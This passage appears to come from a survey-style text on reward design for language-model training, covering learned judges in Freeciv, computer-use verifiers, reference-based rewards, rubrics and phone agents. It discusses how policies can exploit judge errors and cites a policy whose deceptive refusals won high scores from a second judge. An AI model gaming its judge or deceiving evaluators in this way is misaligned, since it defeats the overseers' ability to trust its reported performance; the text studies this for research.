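An independent test in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) had a much less encouraging result. Prakash and Buvanesh trained a small language model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded at first, so it got no reward from outcomes alone. They then added progress rewards from two provers that solved about 65% and 85% of the graphs. This gave half or more of the steps a nonzero advantage, but the model never learned the task and often filled its answers with repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers' approaches were too unlike the model's own.

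No official code was available, so they wrote their own version of the method, which worked on smaller graphs that the model could already solve about 20% of the time. Training on the large graphs worked when they mixed in an equal number of medium-sized ones and rewarded only correct paths. In all of these runs, the outcome check specified the task, and the only difficulty was guiding the model toward a solution.

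Similar rewards exist for agents that act over many turns. *AgentPRM* (2025) scores each step by the success expected after it and by how it relates to earlier steps. *ProCredit* (2026) measures progress with a set of checks and adds the change in progress at each turn to the outcome reward. A run's total reward therefore depends on the outcome and on the run's initial and final progress, so an unfinished run can still earn credit for the checks it passed.

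### Misleading scores in Freeciv

Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, studied Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which visible progress and expected outcome often don't match. Players found cities, research technologies, and trade or fight with one another. The agent, a language model, plays against three of the game's built-in computer players for 120 turns. Its task is to finish with a high score, and the game displays a running score based on things such as citizens, technologies and wonders.

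The running score can be a misleading reward because an early investment can lower it now and raise it later. Liu and colleagues call a pair of positions a scoreboard trap if the one with the higher current score leads to the lower final score. To find traps, they save positions and play each one to the end eight times, with the built-in players making the agent's moves, then average the final scores. They keep a pair only if the two averages differ by more than twice their combined standard error. About 26% of the remaining pairs are traps. In seven other games, including backgammon and Othello, the share ranges from 8% to 68%.

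These labels are values under the built-in players' policy, so a position that those players can exploit but the agent can't would get too high a label. The training data therefore also includes positions from the agent's own games, labelled with the score the agent went on to reach.

The judge, called CivTelescope, is a language model with 7 billion parameters. It reads text descriptions of two positions and predicts which will lead to the higher final score. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,800 pairs and tested it on games that weren't in the training data.

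| Judge | Trap pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Current score | 0% | 100% |
| Same 7-billion-parameter model, untrained | 26.0% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0% | 80.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.3% | 81.8% |
| CivTelescope | 77.5% | 87.8% |

Random guessing would get half of the trap pairs right. All six untrained models got between 26% and 34% right, apparently because they favour whichever position has the higher score. Warning the five frontier models that scores can mislead raised their accuracy only to between 32% and 38%. If 26% of pairs are traps, always picking the position with the higher current score gets 74% of all pairs right, while GPT-6 Astra gets about 69% and CivTelescope about 85%.

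Much of this difference comes from the source of the labels. Liu and colleagues trained two more judges on the same 3,592 pairs, one with labels from the replays and one with GPT-5.6 Sol's preferences. The judge trained on replay labels got 61.0% of trap pairs right, and the one trained on Sol's preferences got 39.1%. A judge trained on another model's preferences tends to learn that model's mistakes too. Each judge was trained only once, and the uncertainty ranges just touch, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

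CivTelescope transferred only partly to a different set of rules, where it got 59.2% of trap pairs right. GPT-6 Astra got 48.8% there, and a network trained to predict the final score directly got 62.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from CivTelescope's result.

### From preferences to a reward

CivTelescope only compares positions, so it doesn't measure how much better one is than another. Liu and colleagues use a reference set of a few positions with known final scores to turn its preferences into a potential. They compare the agent's position with each reference position, average the probabilities that the agent's position wins, and take the score at that point in the set's ranking.

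Suppose the reference positions led to final scores of 8, 14, 22 and 30, and the judge gives the agent's position probabilities of 0.95, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.15 of beating them. The average, 0.6, ranks the agent's position among the references. Spacing the four known scores evenly from 0 to 1 converts that rank into a score. The point 0.6 lies four fifths of the way from 14 to 22, so the potential is 20.4.

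An agent can do well without resembling any of these positions, because they mark neither a route nor a destination, unlike the reference states in the letter example. But the potential can't exceed the highest score in the set, and an improving agent soon reaches that ceiling. Liu and colleagues therefore draw a candidate set from recent games after every four policy updates, and adopt it only if the resulting potential still ranks other recent games well enough by final score. The choice of set can matter a lot. In one run, replacing a set whose scores ranged from 7 to 33 with one that ranged from 2 to 36 turned a falling training score into a rising one.

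The reward for a decision combines later changes in the potential Φ with the actual final score R:

Aₜ = [Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] + λ[Φ(sₜ₊₂) − Φ(sₜ₊₁)] + … + λᵀ⁻ᵗ[R − Φ(s_T)].

In a game with two decisions, potentials of 12, 18 and 16, and a final score of 20, setting λ = 1 gives the first decision 6 − 2 + 4 = 8. This is the final score minus the initial potential, so the judge affects only the baseline. Liu and colleagues use λ = 0.9, which gives 6 − 1.8 + 3.24 = 7.44.

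This small difference grows over a long game. Eighty decisions before the end, the last term has a weight of about 0.0002, so the credit for an early decision comes almost entirely from the judge. If the judge wrongly raises the potential by 10 and corrects the error ten decisions later, the decision that caused the error still receives 6.5 of that 10 as credit. The final score remains the stated objective, but an agent could learn to exploit the judge's errors early in the game.

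### Results of training the agent

Liu and colleagues first trained an agent with 8 billion parameters on the last 20 turns of the game, starting from saved positions, then on the last 40, the last 80 and finally all 120. They compared CivTelescope with a reward for the final score alone and with the running score used as a potential. The table gives the gain in final score during each phase, averaged over three training runs, and the score in full games after the last phase. The hybrid rewards gradually switch to CivTelescope around turn 35.

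| Reward | 20 turns | 40 turns | 80 turns | 120 turns | Score after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 0.53 | 7.11 | 5.04 | 2.87 | 23.21 |
| Running score | 2.72 | 3.68 | 0.83 | 4.87 | 23.29 |
| CivTelescope | 0.62 | 3.61 | 8.94 | 2.77 | 21.30 |
| Running score, then CivTelescope | – | – | – | 5.21 | 22.37 |
| Final score, then CivTelescope | – | – | – | 5.15 | 23.35 |

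With 80 turns left, CivTelescope gained 77% more than the next best reward and was ahead in all three runs. But in full games, the agent trained with it alone finished about two points behind the agents trained with the two simpler rewards. Opponents also eliminated it in 9.7% of games, compared with about 4% for the other two agents.

These results are compatible because a gain measures improvement within one phase, so an agent that starts a phase with more left to learn can gain more and still finish with a lower score. In the 40-turn phase, the agent trained with CivTelescope had gained only half as much as the one trained on final scores. The phases also use different tests. The 80-turn games start from saved positions at turn 40, from which the untrained agent averages 40.7 points. In full games it averages 7.4, because it has to play the opening itself.

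CivTelescope is also weakest in the opening. Between turns 10 and 29, its potential has a rank correlation of only about 0.1 with the final score, compared with about 0.35 for the running score. The hybrids therefore use another reward in the opening. Reversing the order, with CivTelescope first and the final score later, cut the gain to 1.76 in two runs.

In the last phase, CivTelescope and both hybrids continued from agents trained with CivTelescope, while the two simpler rewards continued from agents of their own, so the runs didn't start level. Subtracting each gain from its final score gives the starting score, which should be the same for the three rewards that shared starting agents, but it comes out as 18.5, 17.2 and 18.2. The figures therefore seem to be uncertain by about a point, far more than the best hybrid's lead of 0.06 over the running score, so the full-game results don't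 show that CivTelescope helps.

CivTelescope has an advantage in the middle of the game, even though the running score predicts the final score better at every stage. Between turns 50 and 69, the correlation with the final score is about 0.78 for the running score and about 0.57 for CivTelescope. Much of the running score's accuracy probably comes from differences between starting positions, which the agent can't affect. During those turns, 4% of pairs of games from different starts were traps, compared with 22% of pairs from the same start. The same-start figure matters more because an agent learns from the difference its own decisions make.

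Liu and colleagues came closest to testing whether the judge could specify the task when they replaced the real final score in the reward with CivTelescope's estimate of the final position. In the 40-turn phase, the agent's training score fell by 0.13 points per round of training, while with the real final score it rose by about 1. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this agent skipped the 20-turn phase and its reference set never changed. Its score improved in the 80-turn phase but still ended below that of the agent trained on real final scores.

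### A judge that inspects the result

CivTelescope predicts an outcome that hasn't happened yet, whereas a judge of finished work has to assess one that has happened but may not be visible. The last screenshot of an agent editing a document doesn't show whether the saved file contains the changes, just as the last camera image doesn't show whether the bolt has caught.

*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to seek evidence beyond what it is first shown. The judge reads the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots, then writes a short list of conditions for success and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If it can't reach a verdict, it sends the unresolved conditions to the probe, a separate model that operates the same computer. The probe looks for evidence without trying to repair the agent's work, and the judge updates its list. The judge can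 use the probe at most twice.

The judge has to learn what to check and when to stop. For example, if the task is to add notes to every slide, one slide without notes is enough to show that the task is incomplete. GPT-5.4, which was not trained for this role, requested a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict.

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the judge on about 1,270 examples from another model, Kimi K2.6, keeping only those with correct verdicts. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which a program checks the result of each task. The program records the outcome before the probe runs. The judge gets only one attempt at each finished state, because the probe may change the state and repeating the agent's actions may not recreate it. The reward must therefore measure whether the probe was worth using from a single attempt.

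| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| None, or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If the judge would be right with probability p from the screenshots and q after probing, its expected reward is 1.7p − 0.7 without the probe and q − 0.3 with it. Probing therefore gives a higher expected reward when q is greater than 1.7p − 0.4. If p is 70%, the probe has to raise accuracy above 79%. If p is above about 82%, a judge maximising this reward should never use the probe, even if probing would guarantee a correct verdict. The designer of such a reward decides how many wrong verdicts to accept in return for fewer inspections.

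On OSWorld, the judge's agreement with the checking program rose from 73.7% before training to 79.4% after fine-tuning and 82.0% after reinforcement learning. The table includes two benchmarks the judge was not trained on.

| Judge | Desktop (OSWorld) | Mobile | Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with examples | 81.4% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 68.7% |
| VeriCUA's 4-billion-parameter model, untrained | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
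| Same model, trained | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |

Wang and colleagues then froze the judge and trained an agent with its verdicts as the only reward. They counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in four attempts. Out of 280 tasks, the agent solved 123 before training, 128 after training with the untrained judge and 132 after training with the trained one. On the 74 tasks that involve several applications, none of which the agent had practised, the numbers were 13, 15 and 17. Here a judge did replace the outcome check, and the agent improved slightly. They did not train an agent on the checking program itself, so the effect of the judge's errors is unknown.

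Most of those errors were of the more harmful kind, in which the judge accepts a failure. While the agent trained, the judge agreed with the program on 81.4% of its runs and had a false-negative rate of 4.6%. Nearly all of the remaining disagreements, about 14% of verdicts, must have been accepted failures. The judge used the probe in only about 4% of runs, so it must have accepted most of these failures from screenshots alone.

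### The measure behind the labels

Outcome labels correct several faults of labels based on a recording. Twenty seconds spent looking for a key get no credit unless they make success more likely, and the mail slot gets full credit as soon as the policy that completes the runs can use it. Failed runs, which demonstrations leave out, provide as many labels as successful ones.

Labels based on later outcomes contain only what the outcome measure detects. In mathematics, a program usually checks the final answer and ignores the reasoning. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared judges of individual steps trained on three kinds of label in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. To make the outcome labels, they completed each partial solution eight times and counted a step as correct if any completion reached the right answer. They tested how well each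 judge could choose the best of eight solutions, and how well it could find the first mistake in a solution, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy of the chosen solution | Finding the first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's opinion | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The judge trained on outcomes was slightly better than the other judges at choosing solutions with correct answers, although a majority vote among the eight did better still, at 66.2%. It was by far the worst at finding mistakes, despite having over three times as much training data as the judge trained on people's labels. A wrong step can still get a good label if the model later recovers from it or reaches the right answer by luck. *SCAN* (2025) likewise notes that the labels measure the chance that the model completing the solution will reach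 the answer, not whether the step is sound. Such labels are appropriate when the task is to reach the right answer, but they specify the wrong task when the goal is a valid proof, and adding more of them won't fix that.

All of these judges depend on a measure that someone chose beforehand: an answer key, the final score in Freeciv, or a program that inspects files. The letter robot's designer could fit sensors to a single practice cabinet, train a judge on the results, and then use the judge on cabinets without sensors. The sensors would specify the task, and the judge would apply that specification to the other cabinets as far as it generalised correctly. If the sensors detected the letter and the lock but not a broken vase, the judge would learn to ignore the vase too.

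## Tasks whose outcome cannot be checked

The designer can use sensors to check whether a letter is locked in a cabinet, but not whether the letter is any good. Suppose she now wants a language model to write the letter to a tenant who has withheld rent because of a broken boiler. It has to state how much the tenant owes, explain the legal position and use the right tone.

### Three kinds of missing check

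Researchers often call all such requirements "non-verifiable", but these three lack a check for different reasons.

The amount owed has a right answer, which is in the landlord's accounts. The task lacks only a program that can find the amount in a paragraph and treat "£1,240" and "twelve hundred and forty pounds" as the same. Here a reference supplies the answer, and the judge only has to recognise it when it is worded differently. Anyone who doubts the judge's verdict can check the amount in the accounts.

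The legal explanation has no such key. Only lawyers can tell which explanations are sound, though they would mostly agree. A reference explanation written by a lawyer is one good answer among many, and it doesn't show which of its points another good answer must share. The learned judge has to decide that, and the designer can test its decisions only against the opinions of people who know the law.

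People may disagree about the tone of the letter even when they know everything relevant. The landlord wants it to be firm, while his sister, who owns half the building, wants it to be kind, and neither is mistaken. Using a reference letter as the standard favors one person's preference over the other's, and so does using a judge trained on firm letters or on kind ones. A more accurate judge wouldn't help, because someone first has to decide whose preference it should match.

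Many tasks mix all three, as this letter does. If a judge gives the whole letter a single score, a pleasant tone can make up for a wrong amount.

### Making the reference answer more probable

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, propose a method for questions that have a known answer but no program to recognise it. In their method, VeriFree, the model reads a question x and writes out its reasoning z. The system then inserts the reference answer y* where the model's own answer would go, and the reward is the probability that the model gives to that answer:

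R = π(y* | x, z).

If only one wording is correct, VeriFree's reward equals the average reward from a perfect checker. The checker gives 1 for the correct answer y* and 0 for anything else, so its average reward after reasoning z is the probability that the model then writes y*, π(y* | x, z). If the model would write the correct answer "6" 70% of the time after some reasoning, the checker gives 1 in 70% of attempts and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.7 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's training updates have the same average as the checker's and are never noisier.

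VeriFree also trains the model to write the reference answer after its reasoning, but weights this part of the update by the probability the model assigns to that answer given the reasoning. Two earlier methods give this part full weight. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that reasons its way to 7 apples when the reference answer is 6. Full weight trains the model to write "6" after reasoning that leads to 7.

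The match with a checker breaks down when several wordings are correct. Suppose the reference answer is "8/5", and "1.6" is equally right.

| | Writes "8/5" | Writes "1.6" | Writes a wrong answer | Checker's average reward | VeriFree's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning A | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Reasoning B | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

VeriFree gives B a higher reward, although A leads to a correct answer far more often. With short answers, this problem may disappear during training, because the model also learns to write fractions where the references do, which raises A's reward towards 0.9. When Zhou and colleagues added alternative correct answers to a set of mathematics problems, accuracy improved only slightly.

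The method works less well for long answers, because the probability of the whole reference falls with each token (a word or fragment of a word). If a language model gives each token of the reference a probability of 90%, a six-token answer has a probability of 53%, while a 200-token answer has less than one chance in a billion. Zhou and colleagues trained only on questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. The method suits a short answer such as the amount the tenant owes, but it would give almost no reward to a sound legal explanation worded differently from the lawyer's. Bad reasoning that happens to make the right amount probable would receive full reward, as it would from a checker.

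They trained on roughly 61,000 questions from many fields. They compared VeriFree with training on the verdicts of a small language model that checked each answer against the reference. The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics.

| Model size | Untrained | Trained with the model verifier | Trained with VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
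| 4 billion | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 billion | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

The verifier's reward also penalized bad formatting and answers of the wrong length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verdicts. It still shows that a reference can replace a separate judge when the answer is short and definite.

### Showing the judge a reference

For longer answers, Shi, Liu and colleagues give a language-model judge a reference answer and ask it which of two other answers follows the instruction better (*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, 2026). They tell the judge to check facts against the reference and to disfavor content that goes beyond it.

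Eleven open models judged five sets of answer pairs that people had already compared. The judges agreed with people 73.7% of the time without a reference answer and 79.1% with one written by GPT-4o. Weak judges gained the most. Llama-3-8B's agreement rose from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B's rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. When told just to pick the answer more similar to the reference, the judges still agreed with people 77.7% of the time. Similarity to a good answer was therefore a fairly reliable sign of quality in these pairs, but no policy had yet been trained to produce answers that resemble the reference.

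Under this prompt, a letter that correctly says the tenant may claim compensation loses credit if the lawyer's reference doesn't mention it. A letter that copies the lawyer's structure but gets a date wrong should also lose credit, provided the reference contains the date. If the error concerns something the reference leaves out, the judge can rely only on its own knowledge to detect it.

Shi and colleagues then trained two models on 60,000 instructions. Each model first learned to copy reference answers written by DeepSeek-V3. Next it wrote five answers to each instruction, compared them in pairs, and trained to prefer the best to the worst. The table gives scores on the benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard after different versions of this second stage.

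| How the second stage ranked answers | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second stage | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Word overlap with the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| The model's own judgement, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| The model's own judgement, with the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
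| A separate reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Having the model judge its own answers without a reference added 12 to 16 points, and showing it the reference added another 2 to 6. The reference helped most with coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, it helped Llama considerably but Qwen less.

On both benchmarks, a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from GPT-4, so one learned judge measured the effect of training with another. The training also gave the model little opportunity to exploit the judge's errors, since the model chose only among five answers it had generated before this stage began. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the references, scores 84.8 and 94.9, well above either trained model, so the experiment can't show whether a model trained this way could surpass the source of its references.

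### Training the critic along with the policy

A policy trained against a fixed judge has time to find the judge's errors. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes a method called RARO in which the judge keeps learning. One language model serves as both the policy and the judge, which is called the critic. The policy answers a question, and the critic sees that answer beside an expert's and either says which is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the policy gets 1 when the critic picks the policy's answer. A tie gives each of them a set reward between 0 and 1. If the critic's reward for a tie is 0.55, one of the values tried, it should pick an answer only when it is more than 55% sure.

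This method is adversarial imitation in which the critic compares two answers side by side. The critic can declare a tie, so it doesn't have to choose at random once the answers are equally good. It also continues to train on the policy's old answers, so that it can still recognise the flaws it learned to detect earlier. When Cai and colleagues removed the old answers from the critic's training, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4%.

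RARO was tested on Countdown (a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24), DeepMath (a collection of harder mathematics problems), and writing poems.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 1.5 billion | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 29.6% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7% | 35.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
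| Reward based on the expert answer's probability | 2.2% | 37.7% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 41.3% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reward from a checker | 57.7% | 50.9% | 66.2% | – |

The probability rewards in the third row resemble VeriFree but use the logarithm of the probability or a similar measure, which keeps the rewards for long answers from vanishing. They still measure how well the reasoning predicts the expert's words, which was of little use for poems.

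GPT-5 compared the poems, so the 25% reflects GPT-5's preferences. In training, an excellent poem earns no reward if the critic can tell it from the expert's, even if only by the punctuation. A bad poem that resembles the expert's may earn reward for a while, but the critic is then trained on it. The method specifies that the policy's work should be indistinguishable from the expert's, which is a sensible aim for the legal explanation if the expert is a good lawyer. For the tone, on which the landlord and his sister disagree, whichever of them wrote the examples sets the standard.

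Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to stop the critic from relying on such giveaways. Their critic scores the reasoning as well as the answer. Its good examples include the policy's own attempts whenever their final answer matches the expert's. Its bad examples are attempts with a different answer and expert solutions to which the system has added errors. With these examples, the critic doesn't learn to separate the expert's work from the policy's.

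One version scores reasoning at every token, one at intervals, and one only at the end. The best version beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and question set. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% with a single score at the end, compared with 70.1% with fine-tuning and 38.4% with a score at every token.

Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as needing no external verifier. But on questions with one short answer, a verifier would also check for a match with the expert's answer, so the critic's labels still depend on the outcome. If the task were to write a letter, hardly any of the policy's letters would match the expert's word for word. Almost all of them would be labeled as bad examples, and the critic could go back to distinguishing them from the expert's by style.

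### Scoring against written criteria

A list of criteria makes explicit what a good answer must share with the reference. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have a language model read each question and its reference answer and write such a list, called a rubric, with 7 to 20 items. A judge decides whether an answer meets each item, and the reward is the total weight of the items it meets divided by the total weight of all the items:

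r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ),

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets item j and 0 otherwise. With a single item that a program can check, this is an ordinary outcome check.

One of their examples concerns how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the total deficit is 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 mEq because correcting the whole deficit quickly is risky. The table scores two answers with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training. One follows the reference closely but ends by recommending 1,500 mEq instead of 150. The other only recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk.

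| Criterion | Weight | Long answer, wrong dose | Short answer, right dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only part at first | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the deficit | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the danger of overcorrection | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
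| Reward | | 0.81 | 0.49 |

The answer with ten times the recommended dose wins easily, even though the judge scored every item correctly. Adding up the item scores lets a thorough explanation offset a fatal error. In another version of the method, the judge sees the whole list and gives one score from 1 to 10, so it could treat the overdose as disqualifying. That version did better in the experiments, but the judge again has to decide how much each item matters.

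Not all the rubric criteria come from the reference answer. For a question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, the reference answer is a single sentence that names ethanol. The rubric has seven items, including the polarity of the two solvents and the effect of emulsifiers. The model that wrote the rubric must have taken most of these items from the question or its own knowledge.

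Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several rewards and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which doctors wrote the scoring criteria.

| Training | Score on 1,000 test conversations |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score, no reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
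| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference | 35.9% |

A reference improved both the overall scores and the rubrics, and a rubric written from a reference did about as well as one written by doctors. But in the main comparison, GPT-4o mini both supplied the training rewards and scored the results. Doctors chose the criteria, but none checked whether the trained model's answers met them. A separate test on difficult multiple-choice science questions avoids this problem. In that test, the rubrics improved accuracy by up to 7% relative to a judge's overall score.

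### Agents scored by sub-goals

Writing a program to check every request a phone-operating agent might receive in every app would take enormous effort. The phone maker vivo's AI Lab instead used a language-model judge when it trained its agent on hundreds of real phones with live accounts. Like Hao and colleagues, the lab objects in its *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) to tying the reward to a single route to the goal.

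The judge reads the request, the agent's actions and the screen at every step. It decides how many sub-goals the task requires (N) and how many of them the agent reached (D). If the run took T steps, its reward is

R = 0.5 × D/N + 0.5 × N/T.

This accepts the mail slot and even rewards it for being quick. The formula can also score an unfinished run above a finished one, even when the judge identifies every sub-goal correctly. Suppose a task has four sub-goals. An agent that reaches all of them in 16 steps earns 0.5 for sub-goals and 0.125 for speed, or 0.625 in total. An agent that reaches three and gives up after four steps earns 0.375 and 0.5, or 0.875. By the published formula, giving up on the first step would earn at least 2, so the real system presumably has a limit that the formula omits. The judge also rates each step as necessary, useless or harmful, which may discourage giving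 up.

The lab found that the judge's reliability mattered a great deal. At first, the judge gave one overall verdict and could accept a run that met only one of several conditions. The lab replaced this verdict with a list of conditions, each tied to a particular screen, and required a run to meet all of them. It also had the judge assess every run five times. After these changes, the trained agent's success rate rose from 72.5% to 77.4%.

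That success rate comes from the lab's own benchmark, where several other judges must all agree that a run succeeded, and experts settle the cases where they don't. The final agent scored 87.4% there, and the best rival scored 82.3%. On AndroidWorld, where a program checks the result, the agent scored 84.9%, just behind Qwen3.8-Max at 85.3%. Qwen3.8-Max scored only 64.2% on the lab's benchmark. The agent's large lead over it there may well be legitimate, since nearly 40% of the lab's tasks require knowing when to stop and consult the user, and an agent fails if it makes a payment without asking. But an agent that had learned to satisfy judges would also do unusually well on a benchmark scored by judges. The lab tested its changes to the judge only on its own benchmark, so the AndroidWorld result can't rule this out.

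Games can be easier to check than phones, because a game's program stores the position of every object and could report whether a drawer is locked. An agent might instead practise in a world that a neural network generates frame by frame. If the network stores only images, a checking program has no record of the drawer to read, and a judge has to work from the same images as the agent. A letter in the drawer might even vanish while the camera points elsewhere. It would then be unclear whether the agent had failed, because the world would contain no fact about where the letter was.

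### Does success on checkable tasks transfer?

Someone who wants to use these methods for legal explanations or poems has to rely largely on evidence from other kinds of task.

| Method | Tests with a checkable answer | Tests scored by a judge |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFree | Multiple choice, mathematics | – |
| Reference-guided judging | – | Two benchmarks scored by GPT-4 models |
| RARO | Countdown, mathematics | Poems, scored by GPT-5 |
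| Fanconi and colleagues' critic | Mathematics, science and medical questions | – |
| Rubrics | Multiple-choice science | HealthBench, scored by GPT-4o mini |
| BlueLM-GUI | AndroidWorld | The lab's own benchmark |

Five of the six methods have results on checkable tasks, and four have results from a judge. The only people who assessed what the trained policies produced were the experts who settled split verdicts on phone tasks.

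The case for transfer is that researchers can run a blind test on a checkable task by withholding the check during training and using it only at the end. If a method does well, its success must come from something other than the check, and that source may also be available for essays. VeriFree passed a test of this kind, and RARO came within about three points of a checker's reward on Countdown. However, Cai and colleagues used validation results to choose which version of each model to keep, so the check may have had some influence. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubric methods, argues that criteria also make it possible to verify quality where no other check exists.

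*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves that, when the set of possible reasoning steps is finite, a learner can use correct solutions to build a verifier that accepts those solutions on most problems and never accepts a faulty one. It also extends this aim to problems with many correct solutions of which the learner sees only one. But the result assumes that each solution is either correct or faulty, which fits a proof and perhaps parts of a legal argument, but not the tone of a letter.

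RARO may work less well when answers are harder to check. In Countdown, where the critic can check an answer with simple arithmetic, RARO achieved 94% of the improvement that a checker's reward did. On DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, RARO achieved only 55% to 60%, depending on the size of the model. These are still large improvements. But if this pattern holds, we can't reliably use the Countdown results to predict how well RARO will do on poems.

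Sceptics hold that without an outcome to check, nobody can tell better work from more persuasive work. Their best evidence is Liu and colleagues' policy, whose deceptive refusals also won high scores from a second judge. Anyone looking only at the scores would have thought the writing was better. The Freeciv judge that learned from another model's preferences is another example of models sharing mistakes.

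The sceptics' claim is too strong for the amount owed, which anyone can look up, and probably for the legal explanation. Gunjal and colleagues edited about 3,000 practitioner-approved medical answers to make a worse copy of each, then measured how often judges preferred the original. Judges of every size did better with a rubric. A test like this can separate quality from persuasion without a checkable outcome because the tester knows which answer has the fault, but it covers only the faults the tester thought to introduce. The designer could also pay a lawyer to read a random sample of the letters at intervals during training, without seeing the judge's scores. Liu and colleagues found their policy's trick by reading its outputs.

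The letter's tone should persuade the tenant to pay without resentment, not just persuade the judge. The designer could get a measurable outcome by sending letters in different tones and recording who paid and who complained. She would still have to ask the landlord and his sister how many complaints they would accept in exchange for a month's rent.
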